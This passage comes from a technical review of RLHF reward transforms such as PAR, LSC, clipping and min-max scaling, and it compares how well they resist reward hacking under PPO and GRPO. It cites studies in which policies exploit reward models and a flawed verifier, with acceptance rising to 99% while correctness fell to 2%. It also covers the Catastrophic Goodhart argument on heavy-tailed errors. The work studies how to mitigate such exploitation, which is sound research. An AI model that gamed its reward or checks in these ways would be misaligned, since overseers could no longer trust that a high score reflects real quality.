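| Min-max scaling | 0.074 | 67.0% |
| PAR | 0.11 | 70.8% |

The two runs with the smallest coefficients collapsed, and among the other three the win rate rises with the coefficient. Some of the other results fit as well:

- The late-rising curve $\sigma(3(z-3))$ is bounded like PAR, but its slope at this point is 0.75. That gives a coefficient of only 0.0067, and its policy hacked the reward.
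- The squared-score penalty has the same strength as in Dai and colleagues' later rounds, since a coefficient of 0.005 on the sum of two squares equals 0.01 on their average. It shrinks a gap of 3 to about 2.7, which raises the coefficient by only a tenth.
- Clipping leaves the coefficient at 0.005 in the middle of the scale, and its ceiling rises along with the policy's scores.

This evidence is suggestive at best, given so few runs and a borrowed scale. Fu and colleagues instead argue that large rewards make the value model's task harder, which produces unstable advantages and overly aggressive updates. The comparison with whitening can't rule this out, because min-max scaling also shrinks the rewards that the value model has to predict.

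Raising the KL coefficient improved results with the raw reward, even though the scores stayed unbounded and were not rescaled. This is more direct evidence about the cause of reward hacking, since the gain is hard to explain if large rewards alone were responsible. The experiments lack raw-reward runs at several KL coefficients between about 0.02 and 0.1, plotted with PAR against the KL divergence each run reaches.

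The second pass through the data gives some reason to think that PAR's shape matters too. When the score is five points above the reference, PAR's effective coefficient is 0.75, while min-max scaling's stays near 0.07 at any score. A penalty that strengthens as the score rises could explain why PAR held up for longer, and a fixed $\beta$ on the raw reward would not produce that effect.

### Why did LSC do worse here than in its original tests?

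In Wang and colleagues' experiments, LSC beat the raw reward under both evaluators, but here it finished slightly below the SFT model on AlpacaEval. Its MT-Bench score was still above the SFT model's, so it hadn't collapsed, but its win rate was falling.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps with a batch size of 32, or about 640,000 responses, and found this enough for every run to converge. Fu and colleagues made one pass over 33,000 prompts.

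The small KL coefficient is a more likely cause. It is a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues used for LSC on helpfulness, and about an eighteenth of their smallest for the raw reward. The comparison is rough because the reward models may have different units, but a raw-reward run with such a weak penalty was likely to collapse.

PAR worked better with the small coefficient partly because its reference point is lower. PAR's reference is a typical SFT response, while LSC's is the 85th percentile, about one standard deviation higher. The two curves have nearly the same slope well above their reference points, so LSC starts to flatten at a higher score. Under the assumptions of the table above, LSC would need $\beta\approx0.014$ to match PAR's effective coefficient three points above a typical response.

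The quality of the reference may also have differed. Wang and colleagues trained predictors on 64 responses per prompt. If Fu and colleagues used their default of ten references for LSC too, their estimate of the 85th percentile had a standard error of about 0.4 standard deviations on each prompt, so the curve would have flattened noticeably too early or too late on many prompts.

Nobody has compared LSC and PAR at equal divergence, so we don't know whether LSC would match PAR in a fair test. PAR also bounds rewards from below, which LSC does not.

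Wang and colleagues' data also suggest that the choice of transform matters more when a developer sums several rewards. With a weighted sum of raw scores, the policy pushed harmlessness very high. It kept its helpfulness score up by exploiting the helpfulness reward model more than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did. Summing the transformed rewards reduced this exploitation.

### When does the predicted preference stop tracking quality?

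Fu and colleagues found that, with all the transforms, the win rate measured with DeepSeek-V3 dropped suddenly once the predicted preference exceeded about 0.8.

The raw scores show a similar threshold. Policies trained with the raw reward, running whitening, clipping or LSC all began to hack when their average raw score reached about 6. With PAR and min-max scaling, the average never got that high. This fits the view that hacking depends more on how high a policy's raw score rises than on which transform is used. The threshold of 6 doesn't apply to other reward models because their zero points differ.

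In principle, a predicted preference of 0.8 means the same thing across experiments, but the threshold probably depends on how the policy reached that score. An ordinary SFT response that scores this well may really be good. A policy trained to raise the score learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so the reward model's predictions become unreliable sooner. A better reward model, or one trained on responses closer to the policy's, could move the threshold.

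PAR doesn't enforce a limit at 0.8 either. Its slope there is 0.16, still 64% of the maximum, and the effective coefficient at $\beta=0.005$ is only 0.03. The policy still has an incentive to exceed 0.8, and Fu and colleagues expect hacking to start if training goes on long enough.

A reward can also be usable without being well calibrated. For the methods that changed the reward model, the predicted preference showed no clear relation to the win rate. Fu and colleagues consider those results less meaningful for this reason, but the policy trained with averaged reward models still beat the SFT model 61% of the time.

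### Does hacking require a value model?

Fu and colleagues repeated some of their runs with GRPO, using groups of five responses, and saw no reward hacking, even with the raw reward. Min-max scaling and whitening with running statistics performed like the raw reward, as expected, because GRPO cancels affine changes to the reward. PAR did slightly better late in training. Fu and colleagues attribute the stability to the absence of a value model.

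These runs are a weak test of that explanation. The win rate fell a little toward the end, but the reward model's score fell too, so the runs can't show what happens when a policy successfully optimizes the reward model.

Other experiments found hacking without a value model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO to train policies against reward models fitted to a stronger gold model's choices. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, the gold model preferred a 1.5B Qwen policy's answers to the human-written references 37.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 26.9% afterwards. For a 3B policy, the rate fell from 47.9% to 42.3%.

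They also measured overoptimization in a 1B Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. At $\beta=0.01$, the gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. As the policy drifted, the reward model's accuracy in ranking the policy's own responses dropped toward 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Dr. GRPO omits the division by the group's standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization might still be what protected Fu and colleagues' runs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that group normalization protects against reward hacking by diluting extreme rewards. In its tests on models that handle images and text, GRPO was the hardest to corrupt with an exploitable reward, and RLOO was consistently vulnerable. Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO, a GRPO variant with the same normalization,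 was about as vulnerable as RLOO at 2B parameters and matched GRPO only at 8B.

GRPO's reward normalization didn't prevent reward hacking in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which trained against a flawed program that accepts or rejects answers. Each run used only 320 responses. On average over five seeds, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers already used the exploit before reinforcement learning began, so the policy didn't have to discover it.

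The remedy that Ono and colleagues propose uses information that no transform of the score has. For each response in a group, they calculate how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign of the advantage:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the vector that the reward model computes for the response, and $\bar h$ is the group's average vector. If $\Delta_j$ is small, a slightly different reward model would have pushed the policy the other way, so the method shrinks that response's update or reverses it.

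On the Pythia summaries, the final win rate was 60% with this method and 21% without it. The final gold reward was also higher than the plain run's peak, so the method did better than perfectly timed early stopping. Fu and colleagues didn't find this for any transform. The method still needed the KL penalty, because at $\beta=0.001$ the gold reward collapsed with or without the method.

### Later tests of the sigmoid

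In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) used PAR as a baseline for their method, which replaces responses whose updates conflict with those of the rest of the batch. They trained Qwen3 models on HH-RLHF using GRPO and the ArmoRM reward model, and a Qwen judge scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Training | 1.7B policy | 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| GRPO | 0.835 | 0.867 |
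| GRPO with PAR | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| GRPO with GEOALIGN | 0.889 | 0.889 |

The experiment may hardly have tested PAR, despite the small apparent gain, because ArmoRM's scores are tiny. They averaged 0.051 for the original 1.7B model and 0.084 after GRPO. Over differences of a few hundredths of a point, the sigmoid is almost exactly linear, and GRPO cancels linear rescaling. Unless Zhou and colleagues enlarged the scores first, GRPO with PAR was nearly the same as GRPO alone, and the gains of about 0.01 are mostly noise.

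Their mathematics results give an idea of how large such noise can be. The reward there was 1 or 0, so PAR couldn't have changed the advantages, but average accuracy with PAR was still 0.5 points lower for the smaller model and 0.2 points higher for the larger one.

They also corrupted some of the dialogue rewards, giving below-average responses the group's highest reward and above-average responses its lowest. With 10% of rewards corrupted, the final ArmoRM score was 0.0814 with PAR and 0.0808 without it. A sigmoid can't be expected to help much here, because the corrupted rewards never exceeded the group's highest genuine reward.

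The sigmoid did harm in *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators with a reward model that distinguishes real from generated motion. The reward model's raw outputs were often large in magnitude, so the sigmoid put nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. The differences within each group almost vanished, and training stalled. *SHIFT* went back to the raw outputs and clipped the advantages instead. It had applied the sigmoid without subtracting a reference, so centering should prevent this failure as long as the scale of the scores isn't too large.

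### Heavy tails, and what a cap leaves in place

Theory also supports bounding the reward, because the heavy-tailed errors described earlier can defeat a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model that are no better than it in true quality.

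The proof moves a small probability $p$ onto responses that the SFT model produces with a much smaller probability $q$, which costs roughly $p\log(p/q)$ nats. Suppose the share of responses scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that scores above 1,000 once in every 1,000 responses gains more than one point on average, at a cost of

$$0.001\times\log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}}\approx0.014\text{ nats}.$$

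Aiming for even higher and rarer scores achieves the same gain with even less KL divergence. If the share of outputs scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ instead, a similar gain requires about 1 nat, and aiming for higher scores doesn't reduce that amount.

Bounding the reward of each response removes this loophole. If only the average reward is bounded, as in maximizing $\sigma(\mathbb{E}[r])$, a policy can still get close to the maximum through rare responses with extreme rewards and almost no divergence, so the penalty favors exactly those policies. The transforms in this literature all act on each response's reward before averaging.

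*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead of the reward. It replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes making rare responses common. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, fixing this divergence limits how high the average reward can go.

Heavy-tailed reward scores probably didn't ruin the policies in Fu and colleagues' runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found little to exploit. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

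With light tails, the paper proves that weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better responses, provided that the error is independent of true quality. Real policies get worse, so it concludes that the errors must depend on quality. A reward model can even be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead. Suppose its errors are large for responses within one standard deviation of average quality and zero for all others. The highest scores then go to ordinary responses with lucky errors, and strong optimization never gets past one standard deviation above average. (The paper puts the limit at the average itself, but its own assumptions give one standard deviation.)

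Capping the reward helps with errors of this kind only if they occur at scores above the cap. Suppose 1% of the SFT model's responses contain an exploit that earns the highest scores. With the raw reward and a weak KL penalty, the exploit comes to dominate the policy's responses. If the reward is capped at a score that the exploit and another 9% of responses reach, all of these responses earn the same reward. The optimal policy therefore keeps them in their original proportions, and at most a tenth of its responses contain the exploit. If only 0.5% of responses reach the cap without the exploit, that limit rises to two thirds. If none do, the exploit still dominates.

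An accept-or-reject reward is capped as tightly as a reward can be, and correctness still fell to 2.2% in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

Capping rewards can also introduce errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent, whose true objective has heavy tails. Clipping its profits removes the incentive to pursue the rare huge gains and avoid the rare huge losses that decide the outcome. For language models, *Chasing the Tail* calculates that a reward model that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly is enough to come close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergence. Capping that model's scores at the 90th percentile would give all of those responses the same score, discarding the only correct part of its ranking.
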